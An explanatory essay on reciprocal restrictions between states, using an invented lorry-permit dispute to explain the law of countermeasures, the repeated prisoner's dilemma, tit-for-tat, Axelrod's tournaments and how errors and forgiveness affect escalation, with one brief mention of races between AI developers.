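# Reciprocal restrictions between states and between AI developers: when they hold and when they escalate

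## What is a reciprocal restriction?

A reciprocal restriction is a limit that one party imposes or maintains because of what another party restricts. A state may raise a tariff because a trading partner raised one, require visas from citizens of countries that require them from its own, or refrain from testing a weapon as long as its rival does. Companies can do the same. Reciprocity is particularly important for developers of artificial intelligence (AI), because a developer that slows down alone may fall behind one that does not. Some reciprocal restrictions leave both sides freer or safer, while others escalate into a conflict that neither side wanted.

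Whelan points out in *Reciprocity in Public International Law* that people use "reciprocity" to mean both reprisal, an eye for an eye, and the return of a kindness. An invented case helps to keep these meanings apart.

### Two countries and their lorries

Eastland and Westland are neighbours, and each licenses 1,000 of the other's lorries a year to carry goods across the border. One January, Eastland cuts the number of licences for Westland's lorries to 500. Westland's government now has to decide how to respond.

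Westland could let in only 500 of Eastland's lorries. That would be a *retaliatory restriction*, one imposed because the other state imposed a restriction first. It would also be a *mirror-image restriction*, one of the same kind and scope as the original. Westland could instead put a duty on Eastland's cheese, set so that Eastland's dairies lose as much as Westland's hauliers have lost. This would follow the rule of *equivalence*, under which a response should equal the original measure in size or value, whatever field it falls in.

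A response can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a permit earns a Westland haulier 20,000 euros a year, while an Eastland haulier, who drives a smaller lorry, earns 10,000. Eastland's cut then costs Westland's firms 10 million euros a year, but the same cut by Westland would cost Eastland's firms only 5 million. To reach 10 million with permits alone, Westland would have to cancel all 1,000 permits held by Eastland's hauliers. Westland would consider that an equal response, but Eastland, counting permits, would consider it twice the size of the original cut and might respond with another restriction.

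Under *reciprocal restraint*, each side limits itself on the condition that the other does too. Suppose that both governments also pay part of their own hauliers' fuel bills, each hoping to undercut the other's firms, and they agree that neither will pay the subsidy as long as the other doesn't. Each government then limits itself, which the other welcomes. With the permits, each limits the other, and each country as a whole would rather have neither cut. A retaliatory restriction therefore succeeds when it brings about its own removal, whereas a restraint succeeds for as long as it stays in force. If Eastland resumes its fuel subsidy, Westland's most obvious response is to resume its own.

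Restraint is also harder to watch. Westland's drivers notice a missing permit at the border, but a government can hide a fuel subsidy in the accounts of a state oil company. *Verification* is how one party checks that the other keeps a limit. Here it might mean auditors with access to both treasuries' books. How quickly they work matters as much as how well. The *response window* is the period after a breach begins when the other party's response can still undo the breacher's advantage. If a secret subsidy would bankrupt Westland's hauliers in six months and the auditors report once a year, Westland may learn of the breach too late to save them.

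### Contingency and equivalence

Discussions of reciprocity between states usually start with the work of the American political scientist Robert Keohane. In *Reciprocity in international relations*, Keohane (1986) observed that world politics has no common government, so cooperation cannot depend on central enforcement and has to be consistent with self-help. Reciprocity seems to offer a way to achieve this. Keohane's definition, quoted in *Trump, Reciprocity, and the Liberal International Order* (Peeler, 2018), sets two conditions. The first is contingency, meaning that what each party does depends on what the other did before, with good returned for good and bad for bad. The second is equivalence, which Keohane deliberately kept loose by requiring only that the values exchanged be "roughly equivalent".

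A restriction is reciprocal only if the side imposing it would lift it if the other side lifted its own. If Eastland and Westland both halve their permits after the same run of motorway accidents, their restrictions match but are not reciprocal, because Westland would keep its restriction even if Eastland restored its permits. A restriction that a government describes as a response to another's can also fail this test if the government wanted it anyway.

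Keohane then distinguished two forms. In *specific reciprocity*, named partners exchange items of equal value in a definite order, as when Westland restores 100 permits because Eastland has just restored 100. In *diffuse reciprocity*, the partners may be a group, nobody measures equivalence closely, and cooperation relies more on a sense of obligation. Peeler gives the example of unconditional most-favoured-nation treatment in the World Trade Organization (WTO), which requires each member to offer all other members the best terms it offers any country. An example with lorries would be a union of twelve countries that open their roads to one another's hauliers without checking whether each has received as much as it gave. Keohane remarked in a note that such cooperation depends on the group continuing to function, not on what any particular member did last.

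Keohane took the distinction from the sociologist Peter Blau, who had contrasted economic exchange, where the parties specify the benefits exactly and need no trust, with social exchange, where they leave the return somewhat open. Because the specific form needs no trust, rivals tend toward it, but they must then agree on what counts as equal, which was the difficulty in the lorry example. In the abstract of his 1986 article in International Organization, Keohane wrote that neither form is a perfect formula for cooperation.

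Some forms of reciprocity fall between these two. *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002) classifies reciprocity by whether concessions must match in value and whether they must match in timing, which gives four types instead of two. Westland might accept as fair a full return of its permits spread over three years, or a prompt return of only some of them. An observer who looks only for equal and immediate responses would not recognize either as reciprocity.

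A party does not always respond in the same field as the original act. *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010), a review of the research, describes a study by Dixon of American and Soviet conduct in the Cold War, in which whether the response came in the same field depended on what that field was. A party may also choose not to respond to a breach for a while. Peeler uses "positive reciprocity" for continued compliance that aims to bring the other side back into compliance. One practical motive he lists is that the injured state may want to verify that a violation took place before it commits one itself.

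### Retorsion and countermeasures

International lawyers instead classify these answers by whether they would be unlawful on their own. If no treaty fixes the number of permits, neither Eastland nor Westland breaks a promise by halving them. Westland's answering cut is then *retorsion*, which the International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, describes as unfriendly conduct consistent with all the state's obligations. Embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid are typical examples.

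If a treaty guarantees 1,000 permits, however, Eastland's cut is a breach, and so, on its face, is Westland's. Under the United Nations' *Article 22. Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act*, Westland's cut is not wrongful if it qualifies as a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful act by which an injured state tries to make the wrongdoer comply.

To qualify, Westland has to meet several conditions that the International Law Commission set out. It must first demand that Eastland restore the permits, and it must offer to negotiate. It may act only to make Eastland comply and repair the damage, not to punish it. The measure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, so Westland may suspend Eastland's permits but should avoid steps that would prevent the old arrangement from resuming. Westland also acts at its own risk, because its response is itself a breach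 if Eastland never broke the treaty.

A countermeasure must also be proportionate. Under the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, it must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. It need not exactly equal the injury. The commentary to the article describes an arbitration in which France had refused to let Pan Am change to an aircraft of another size in London on flights from the American west coast, and the United States had suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The American response was harsher in money terms, but the tribunal allowed it because it also weighed the principle at issue for American air transport policy. The tribunal admitted that its estimate was "very approximative", and one arbitrator had serious doubts. In a later case, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia's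 diversion of the Danube, after Hungary had refused to complete a joint dam project, was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of a fair share of the river.

These rules don't require Westland to respond to a restriction on lorries by restricting lorries itself. The International Law Commission considered such a limit and rejected it. The injured state may have no matching obligation to suspend, and some obligations, such as those that protect human rights, should not be suspended against anyone. Requiring a response in kind would also reward the worst conduct, since the victim could not decently copy it. The Commission added that a response is more likely to be judged proportionate if it involves the same obligation or a closely related one.

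The proportionality test does not apply to acts of retorsion, because they fall outside the Commission's articles. If no treaty binds the two countries, Westland could respond to the loss of 500 permits by banning all of Eastland's lorries, and the law of countermeasures would not limit that response.

### Why both sides restrict

The *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose once without knowing the other's choice, can explain Eastland's first cut. Suppose that when a country halves the other's permits, its own hauliers gain business at home, and that they lose business abroad if the other country halves theirs. The table shows the points each government gives each outcome, with Westland's first.

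| | Eastland keeps 1,000 permits | Eastland halves them |
|---|---|---|
| Westland keeps 1,000 permits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Westland halves them | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Eastland keeps its permits, Westland gets 3 points for keeping its own and 5 for halving them. If Eastland halves its permits, Westland gets 0 points for keeping its own and 1 for halving them. Westland therefore does better by halving, whatever Eastland does. Eastland faces the same payoffs, so both halve their permits and get 1 point each, when they would have gotten 3 each if both had kept them.

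Game theorists call the halving move *defection*, a move that gains at the other side's expense, here by restricting the other side or breaking a shared limit. Keohane defines the game by each player's order of preference, from best to worst: defecting alone, cooperating together, defecting together, and cooperating alone. If the game is played only once, any four numbers in that order give the same result. A promise made beforehand does not help, because it does not change the numbers in the table.

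In the one-round game, both governments move once and the game ends when they see the result, so neither restriction can be a response to the other. Responding takes at least a second round, which allows strategies such as *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move, and *generous tit-for-tat*, which lets a fixed share of the other side's defections go unanswered. Whether the prospect of a response deters a government depends on how much it cares about the next round. The *discount factor* expresses this as a weight between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a point next year is worth nine tenths of a point now.

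Some exchanges of restrictions have different payoffs, which change the effect of responding in kind. In the *stag hunt*, named for hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, each country likes mutual openness best and restricts only because it fears the other will. Responding in kind may confirm that fear, so reassurance can achieve more than a threat.

In the game of *chicken*, two drivers race toward each other until one swerves. Two countries are in the same position when restriction on both sides is the worst result for both, for example because factories in both countries would run out of parts. The threat of retaliation may therefore deter the first restriction, but once that restriction is in place, retaliating leaves the injured country worse off than giving way.

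Crescenzi and colleagues also discuss deadlock, in which both sides prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. They report work by Downs and others on arms races, where domestic pressure for military spending can produce such preferences. In the lorry example, the cause might be two haulage lobbies that each want foreign hauliers off the road. Repeating the game does not help then, because neither side gains from a return to openness, though a bargain that includes another issue might. Deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma can look identical from outside, with 500 permits on each side and two governments blaming each other. Only evidence about what each government would accept in exchange for lifting its cut can distinguish them.

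### Three outcomes

After Westland has answered, the exchange can go three ways. Eastland may restore its permits and Westland may follow, which ends the restriction. Both may stay at 500 for years while hauliers sell lorries and shippers turn to the railway, so that the restriction settles at a level both can tolerate, even if neither would have chosen it. Or the restriction may grow, with Westland banning every lorry, Eastland closing its ports to Westland's ships, and Westland ceasing to buy Eastland's electricity. This is *escalation*, a sequence in which each answer is larger or wider than the measure it answers.

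Restrictions can also grow without escalation in this sense. Eastland might withdraw another 100 permits every January, and Westland might match each cut exactly, until the border is shut. The restrictions grow because Eastland keeps initiating new cuts, which Westland's matching cuts fail to deter.

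## When does the threat of an answer in kind keep two rivals cooperating?

Suppose Eastland and Westland reset their lorry permits every January, with no agreed end date. Neither can bind itself by a promise, because no higher authority can hold a state to its word (Oye 1985, *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*). But each government can make next year's permits depend on what the other does this year. Whether that is enough to keep them cooperating depends largely on the discount factor, written δ below.

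### How patient a government has to be

The harshest threat is a permanent one. Westland announces that it will keep all 1,000 permits as long as Eastland does, but that after a single cut it will halve its own for ever. If Eastland leaves the permits alone, it gets 3 points every year. A point next year is worth δ now, a point the year after is worth δ², and so on, so the total is

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

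If Eastland cuts, it gets 5 points in the first year and 1 in every later year:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is worthwhile if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Eastland gains 2 points once from the cut and loses 2 points in every later year. When δ is 1/2, those later losses are worth exactly 2 points now, which cancels the gain.

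Tit-for-tat is a milder threat than a permanent cut, so it deters only a more patient opponent. If Eastland cuts permits for one year and then restores them, it gets 5 points, then 0 while Westland copies the cut, then 3 again. Compared with cooperating throughout, it gains 2 points in the first year and loses 3 in the second, so cooperation is worthwhile only if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. Cutting every other year gives the same threshold, and cutting permanently is worthwhile only if δ is below 1/2. A government with a discount factor of 0.6 would therefore cooperate under the threat of a permanent cut but exploit tit-for-tat.

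Westland could also threaten a punishment of fixed length, with both sides at 500 permits for some years before they cooperate again. A two-year punishment deters Eastland if δ is at least 0.62, and a three-year punishment does if δ is at least 0.54.

The discount factor, δ, reflects both impatience and the chance that future cooperation will lose its value. If Eastland values next year at 0.95 of this one, but there is a 30 per cent chance that a new railway will make the permits worthless by then, δ is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, just too low for tit-for-tat. Slow detection also weakens the threat. If Westland needs n years to notice a cut, the permanent threat works only if δⁿ is at least 1/2. At a discount factor of 0.8, it works if Westland takes three years to notice, but not if it takes four.

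The payoffs matter as much as patience. If cutting alone earned Eastland 4 points instead of 5, the permanent threat would work from 1/3 upwards. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that cooperation is more likely when exploiting the other side gains little and mutual restriction does a lot of harm. Both effects follow from the arithmetic above. He added that cooperation is also more likely when being exploited does little harm. That harm does not appear in the condition for the permanent threat, because the calculation assumes that Westland is certain to cooperate at the start.

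The payoff from being exploited matters once a government doubts that its rival will reciprocate. Suppose δ is 0.9 and Westland thinks Eastland may always cut, whatever Westland does. If Westland would earn 0 points in a year of being exploited, opening its roads is worth the risk as long as it thinks there is at least a 6 per cent chance that Eastland will reciprocate. If it would lose 20 points that year, the chance must be at least 57 per cent.

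### Why repetition does not guarantee cooperation

Under these conditions mutual openness is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. There are many other equilibria, including permanent mutual restriction, which is an equilibrium at any discount factor. If Eastland is going to halve its permits every year whatever Westland does, Westland's best response is to do the same, and vice versa.

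Lopsided arrangements can also last. Eastland might halve its permits every second year while Westland never cuts its own, which gives Eastland an average of 4 points and Westland 1.5. Westland would resent this, but it would get only 1 point if both sides restricted permanently. At a discount factor of 0.9, the threat of permanent restriction is enough to keep both countries to the arrangement.

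Game theorists call the general result the *folk theorem* because it was widely known among them before anyone published it. If the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can persist if it gives each player more on average than that player could secure while the other tried to minimize their payoff.

So repetition makes cooperation possible, but knowing only that two rivals deal with each other every year and can retaliate is not enough to predict it. Two governments with the same payoffs and patience may end up with open roads or a standoff, depending on what each expects of the other. The theorem also makes the theory hard to refute, since patient rivals could sustain nearly any record of restrictions.

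### Whether Westland would carry out its threat

A threat deters only if the other side believes it. Game theorists call a pair of strategies *subgame perfect* if following them is each side's best choice from every point the game could reach, including points after one side has departed from its strategy. Tit-for-tat generally fails this test.

Suppose both governments play tit-for-tat, and Eastland cuts its permits once before going back to its strategy. The next year, Westland copies the cut while Eastland copies Westland's earlier openness, so only Westland restricts. They swap roles every year after that. Westland earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, whereas it would have earned 3 every year if it had let the cut pass. Retaliating is better only if 5 ≥ 3 + 3δ, so δ can be at most 2/3. But deterring Eastland in the first place took a δ of at least 2/3. Except at exactly 2/3, then, governments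 patient enough to be deterred by tit-for-tat would do better not to retaliate as it requires.

Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn't Subgame Perfect*, part of an online course, therefore describes the strategy as credible only at a single, unrealistically exact value of the discount factor. With the lorry payoffs, no value works. The other conditions require δ to be exactly 2/3. But if both countries happen to cut in the same year, tit-for-tat requires both to go on cutting, and each is willing to do so, rather than reopen first, only if δ is at most 1/4.

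The permanent threat passes the test, because once both sides restrict permanently, neither gains by reopening alone. But they could agree to reopen together. Each loses 2 points a year in the standoff, so if Eastland apologizes and proposes a fresh start, Westland gains by accepting. If Eastland foresees this, the threat deters it less. A fixed term of mutual restriction also passes the test and leaves less to renegotiate, though Westland may still be tempted to end it early.

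### Axelrod's tournaments

These calculations assume that each government knows the other's strategy. In 1979 the American political scientist Robert Axelrod wanted to learn how to play well without that knowledge. He invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs, and received 14. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The payoffs were the same as in the lorry example.

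Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first. It averaged 504 points a match, according to scores reprinted in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015), where constant mutual cooperation earns 600 and constant mutual defection 200. The top eight programs were all what Axelrod called "nice", meaning they did not defect first, or did so only at the very end.

Axelrod published an analysis and invited new entries for a second tournament, which had 63 programs. The players did not know how long a match would last. Under the rules, each move had a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last, but Axelrod actually drew five match lengths beforehand and used them for every pair. Tit-for-tat won again. He credited its success to being nice, quick to retaliate, quick to forgive and easy for the other player to understand. But the stopping rule amounts to a discount factor of about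 0.997 per move, so the result is little evidence of how tit-for-tat fares against impatient rivals.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code of the entries and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs. A similar but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so with different random numbers Axelrod might have announced another winner. The other entries also suited tit-for-tat. Entrants knew that it had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or worked well with it, so players cooperated on three quarters of all moves.

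Tit-for-tat does worse against other sets of strategies. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies to the original entries, the best of the originals was Borufsen's program, in 16th place, and tit-for-tat ranked below it. Tit-for-tat also never won in 50,000 runs of a 176-strategy tournament reported in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017).

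Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran the broadest test, in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*. They drew about 11,400 random line-ups from a pool of 195 strategies and tested each under four sets of rules, which varied whether matches had a fixed length and whether moves sometimes went wrong. No strategy did well under all four, and plain tit-for-tat was not among the top 15 under any.

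Their results support some of Axelrod's advice. Not defecting first still helped when matches were long and moves never went wrong. Reciprocating helped too, with faster retaliation in short matches. But Axelrod also advised against being envious or clever, and many of the winners were complex, somewhat exploitative programs. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that these programs took advantage of weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones. Winners also tended to cooperate about as often as the average player in their tournament. This may explain tit-for-tat's early success, since a player that copies its opponents ends up close to that average.

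This is only indirect evidence about states. A tournament rewards a program for its average score against many opponents, so the program can make up for a bad result against one with good results against others. Westland has one neighbour to the east and needs a response that will make that neighbour cooperate. The tournaments undermine the claim that tit-for-tat is the best general answer to a rival, but not the calculation that a sufficiently patient rival does better by cooperating with tit-for-tat.

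### A known last round

The calculations also depend on the exchange having no known end. Suppose instead that the permits will be abolished after exactly 20 years. In year 20, neither government has future cooperation to lose, so both halve their permits. Both know this in year 19, so nothing they do then can affect year 20, and they halve their permits that year too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so cooperation fails from year 1.

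Cooperation unravels in this way only if both sides know the end date for certain. A 10 per cent chance each year that the permits will end only lowers the discount factor by a tenth. Even a known last year need not destroy cooperation in a stag hunt, where each side wants to stay open as long as the other does, because neither gains by cutting permits that year if the other stays open.

Axelrod's first tournament had a known last round, which in theory should lead programs to defect from the start. They did not, but some defected near the end. The programs ranked second and sixth each scored 600 against tit-for-tat, which scored 595. Those scores result if a program cooperates for 198 moves and then defects on the last two, because tit-for-tat can retaliate for the first defection but not the second.

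A five-point margin made little difference in the full tournament, but it matters much more in a final between cooperative programs. Rapoport and colleagues recalculated the results as a two-stage contest in which the winners of three groups of five met in a final. They did this for all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. The two late defectors won 30 and 25 per cent of these contests, and tit-for-tat won 11 per cent.

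### A decisive win

The threat of a response in kind does not deter a first defection that leaves nobody able to respond. Suppose Eastland's cut has a probability p of bankrupting all of Westland's hauliers, after which Eastland collects 5 points a year permanently. Otherwise, Westland survives and restricts permanently. Eastland then cooperates only if δ(1 − p) is at least 1/2. In effect, the discount factor is multiplied by Westland's chance of survival. At δ = 0.9, cooperation fails once p exceeds 44 per cent, and above 50 per cent it fails however patient Eastland is.

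A larger prize lowers these limits. If winning brought 20 points a year, Eastland with a discount factor of 0.9 would cut as soon as its chance of success passed about 9 per cent. A contest to build a weapon that would disarm the other side might have payoffs like these, and some people think a contest to develop the first sufficiently capable AI might too. The danger is also self-reinforcing, because a government that fears a decisive move by its rival has a reason to move first.

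### More than two countries

When only two countries are involved, Westland knows who cut the permits and can respond to that country alone. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in their 1985 article *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, argued that reciprocity becomes harder to use as the number of players grows. The others may be unable to tell who defected or to punish the defector without hurting everyone else, and each may prefer to leave the punishing to someone else.

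Suppose twelve countries maintain a mountain road. Each is supposed to pay 1 point a year into a fund, and each point paid is worth a quarter of a point to every country. If all twelve pay, each receives 3 points in benefits and has 2 left after paying. If one country stops paying, it gets 2.75, because it still uses the road.

The others could threaten to close the fund for good if anyone fails to pay. That would deter any country with a discount factor above 0.27. But once one country has stopped paying, the eleven others still get 1.75 points each by carrying on, and would get nothing by closing the fund. They therefore have good reason to tolerate the defector, which may encourage a second country to stop. Even if seven countries had stopped, the remaining five would gain 0.25 points each by carrying on. Four would break even, and only when three were left would they do better to close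 the fund.

A toll on the defector's lorries would hurt the right country, but whoever collects it may have to bear the defector's retaliation alone, so each of the other eleven countries would prefer that another do it. This is why Oye listed reducing the number of parties as a way to promote cooperation, along with changing the payoffs and making the future matter more. For instance, twelve countries can split a general bargain into agreements between pairs, but an agreement between two countries may leave out others whose conduct matters to both.

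### When the rival's gain counts as a loss

Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments on total points, although it can never outscore its opponent in a match. When Rapoport and colleagues ranked the first tournament by matches won instead, tit-for-tat came last. Governments may also care about doing better than their rivals. The American political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states turn down profitable agreements when they fear that a partner will gain more and later use the advantage against them.

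To see how much this matters, suppose each government subtracts k times the other's points from its own. Cutting alone is still worth 5, because the other side gets 0. Mutual openness is now worth 3 − 3k, mutual restriction 1 − k, and being the only one to stay open −5k. Against the permanent threat, the lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation is the immediate gain from cutting divided by the gap between cutting alone and mutual restriction:

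[5 − (3 − 3k)] / [5 − (1 − k)] = (2 + 3k)/(4 + k)

The same substitution for tit-for-tat gives (2 + 3k)/(3 + 2k).

| Weight on the rival's points (k) | Lowest δ, permanent threat | Lowest δ, tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When k = 1, each government cares only about the difference between the two scores. Mutual openness and mutual restriction are then both worth 0, so neither government gains from cooperating. When k is below 1, concern about relative gains makes cooperation harder but still possible. For example, a government with a discount factor of 0.9 would still cooperate under the threat of permanent restriction if it subtracted three quarters of its rival's points from its own.

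Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the objection is much weaker when there are more than two states. In a simple version of the point, using the same formula, suppose Westland has k = 1 but compares itself with the average of four equal rivals. Eastland's points make up a quarter of that average, so in dealings with Eastland the effective k is 0.25 and the permanent threat works from 0.65. Westland would also fall behind the other rivals if it refused to trade with Eastland while they traded among themselves. This reply applies less to two leading powers that measure themselves mainly against each other, and Snidal accepted that the objection is strongest when there are only two states.

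Robert Powell questioned whether k is a fixed preference. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), he modelled two states that care only about their own gains but may be able to fight later. If the expected losses from fighting are small enough, the state that gains more from an agreement can use its lead against the other, so the other refuses the agreement. If the expected losses are too large, the lead poses no such threat and cooperation can survive. States in this model therefore appear to care about relative gains only when a rival could use its gains to harm them.

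Neither reply gives a value of k for any actual pair of states, and governments that want to refuse an agreement may exaggerate their fears. But Powell's argument suggests that k depends on what is being traded. Westland has little reason to mind if Eastland earns slightly more from trading cheese, but if Eastland would earn slightly more from trading missile parts, Westland has to consider what those missiles could do to it. The same two governments may therefore cooperate on cheese and refuse to trade missile parts.

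## Why do some exchanges of restrictions die down and others grow?

The calculations so far assume that Eastland and Westland know exactly what the other did, and that each answers a cut in permits with an equal cut. Real governments misread each other, misjudge how severe their own retaliation is, and often do not know why the other side acted. Any of these problems can prolong an exchange of restrictions, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

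### What one mistake does to tit-for-tat

Suppose both governments play tit-for-tat and both roads are open. One January a clerk in Eastland's transport ministry loses half the renewal forms, so border guards turn back 500 of Westland's lorries. Westland cannot tell whether Eastland did this deliberately.

| Year | Westland | Eastland | Points (Westland, Eastland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | open | 3, 3 |
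| 2 | open | cuts by mistake | 0, 5 |
| 3 | cuts | open | 5, 0 |
| 4 | open | cuts | 0, 5 |
| 5 | cuts | cuts by a second mistake | 1, 1 |
| 6 | cuts | cuts | 1, 1 |

After the first mistake, the two countries take turns retaliating, and each averages 2.5 points a year. This echo continues until one of them makes another mistake. In year 5, Eastland was due to stay open but restricted by mistake, which left both countries restricting. If Westland had instead forgotten to retaliate that year, both roads would have been open again.

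A mistake during the echo ends it and is equally likely to leave both roads open or both restricted. A mistake in either of those states starts the echo again. In the long run, the countries spend a quarter of their years with both roads open, a quarter with both restricted and half taking turns restricting. Each country averages 3/4 + 1/4 + 2.5/2 = 2.25 points a year, the same as if both decided by coin toss each year.

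This result does not depend on the error rate. If mistakes are rare, the countries stay open longer before the first one, but they also stay in a standoff longer before another mistake ends it. The error rate does affect how quickly the average falls. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the expected score is still about 2.6 in year 50, and a government with a discount factor of 0.9 would value the whole sequence at 2.90 points a year, close to 3. With a 10 per cent chance of error, that value falls to 2.50.

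The figure of 2.25 also assumes that mistakes turn restrictions into openness as often as the reverse. If a government sometimes restricts by mistake but never opens by mistake, nothing can end a standoff between two tit-for-tat players, and the average eventually falls to 1. If mistakes only turn restrictions into openness, the roads never close. Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, studied such lopsided errors in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which he considered representative of many situations in security and trade. He found that the effect on strategies depends heavily on the direction of the errors. Errors toward cooperation can free forgiving strategies from permanent defection or out-of-step retaliation, but they also expose those strategies to exploitation. For instance, if Eastland's real cuts sometimes look like compliance, Westland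 does not retaliate when they do.

### Forgiveness and contrition

Generous tit-for-tat shortens the echo by leaving some cuts unanswered. Per Molander (1985) and the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992) worked out how generous a player can safely be. Let g be the probability that Westland ignores a cut. A one-year cut still gains Eastland 2 points at once, but it now costs 3 points the next year only with probability 1 − g. For a very patient Eastland, the cut does not pay as long as

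3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g ≤ 1/3

Westland must also deter a permanent cut. If Eastland cut permanently, it would get 5 points whenever Westland forgave and 1 point otherwise. That averages 1 + 4g, which is no more than 3 as long as g is at most 1/2. The first limit is lower, so with the lorry payoffs Westland can forgive at most one cut in three.

If players of tit-for-tat forgive one cut in three, a mistake leads to two retaliatory cuts on average before someone forgives. When 1 per cent of moves go wrong, two players of this "generous" tit-for-tat average 2.97 points per round in the long run, compared with 2.25 for two players of plain tit-for-tat. Even forgiving one cut in ten raises the average to 2.91. Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations in which moves sometimes went wrong and successful strategies became more common. The philosopher Patrick Grim recounts that generous tit-for-tat, rather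 than the plain version, eventually won in those simulations.

Forgiveness makes exploitation easier. If Westland plays plain tit-for-tat, a neighbour that cuts every year averages 1 point a year, and so does Westland. If Westland forgives a third of the cuts, the neighbour's average rises to 2.33 and Westland's falls to 0.67. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation*, a study of tournaments in which players could not monitor each other perfectly, found a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit.

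Eastland's impatience and the predictability of Westland's forgiveness both limit how much Westland can forgive. An impatient government gives less weight to next year's retaliation, so the safe rate falls to 1 − 2/(3δ), where δ is Eastland's discount factor. Westland can forgive about 26 per cent of cuts at a discount factor of 0.9, about 17 per cent at 0.8, and none at 2/3. Eastland can also exploit a predictable rule. If Westland retaliated only after two cuts in a row, a strategy called *tit-for-two-tats*, Eastland could cut every other year without retaliation and average 4 points to Westland's 1.5. Forgiving at random prevents Eastland from timing its cuts in this way, though a minister may find it hard to explain a random decision to Westland's hauliers.

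Under *contrite tit-for-tat*, the side that made a mistake accepts the retaliation for it. After the clerk loses the forms, Westland retaliates for one year. Eastland knows that it was at fault, so it does not retaliate in turn, and both roads are open the following year. Because Westland can retaliate against every cut, Eastland gains nothing by cutting on purpose.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the two remedies, generous and contrite tit-for-tat, using tournaments, simulated populations and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to errors. When they had, contrite tit-for-tat was even more effective because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.

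Contrition works only if both sides agree on who was at fault. Suppose Eastland issued all 1,000 permits but Westland's statisticians miscounted them, so Westland retaliates for a cut that never happened. Eastland considers itself innocent, so it treats this as a fresh offence and retaliates. Westland thinks it has already settled the matter, so it treats Eastland's retaliation as another offence. The two keep retaliating, as they would under plain tit-for-tat. Contrition can therefore end the retaliation that follows a lost form, but not the retaliation that follows a disputed count. For a disputed count, the two countries need either forgiveness or better verification.

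### How people respond to uncertain defections

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people handle such errors in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). They had 384 participants at a Harvard laboratory play repeated prisoner's dilemmas by computer with anonymous partners. After each round the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, and players changed partners when it ended. In the main treatments the computer switched each move to its opposite with probability 1/8. Players learned when the computer had switched their own move but not when it had switched their partner's, so someone who saw a defection could not know whether the partner had meant it.

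A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment. When the partner received only 3, no equilibrium involved cooperation, and participants cooperated on 32 per cent of moves in their last four games. In the other three treatments they cooperated on 49 to 61 per cent of moves.

Participants in those three treatments were also slow to retaliate. After a partner's first defection, they kept cooperating 63 to 67 per cent of the time. The control treatments suggest that uncertainty explains much of this. When cooperation gave the partner 8 points, participants kept cooperating after a first defection 42 per cent of the time if there were no errors and 77 per cent of the time at an error rate of 1/16. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error. Players who had already retaliated also returned to cooperation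 more often when moves could go wrong, 32 per cent of the time at an error rate of 1/8 compared with 19 per cent without errors.

Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated how many points various strategies would earn per game against the mixture of strategies that participants actually used.

| Strategy | Cooperation gives partner 3 points | Cooperation gives partner 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 21.04 |
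| Retaliate permanently after one defection | 3.02 | 23.99 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 29.67 |

The order in the second column is the reverse of the order in the first. Leniency helped players when cooperation was valuable and many others were willing to cooperate, but hurt them when cooperation was worth little and many others defected whatever happened. Only an estimated 6 to 9 per cent of players used plain tit-for-tat in the three more cooperative treatments. It was not an equilibrium there either, because a player facing tit-for-tat would have done better never to retaliate, which ends the echo at once.

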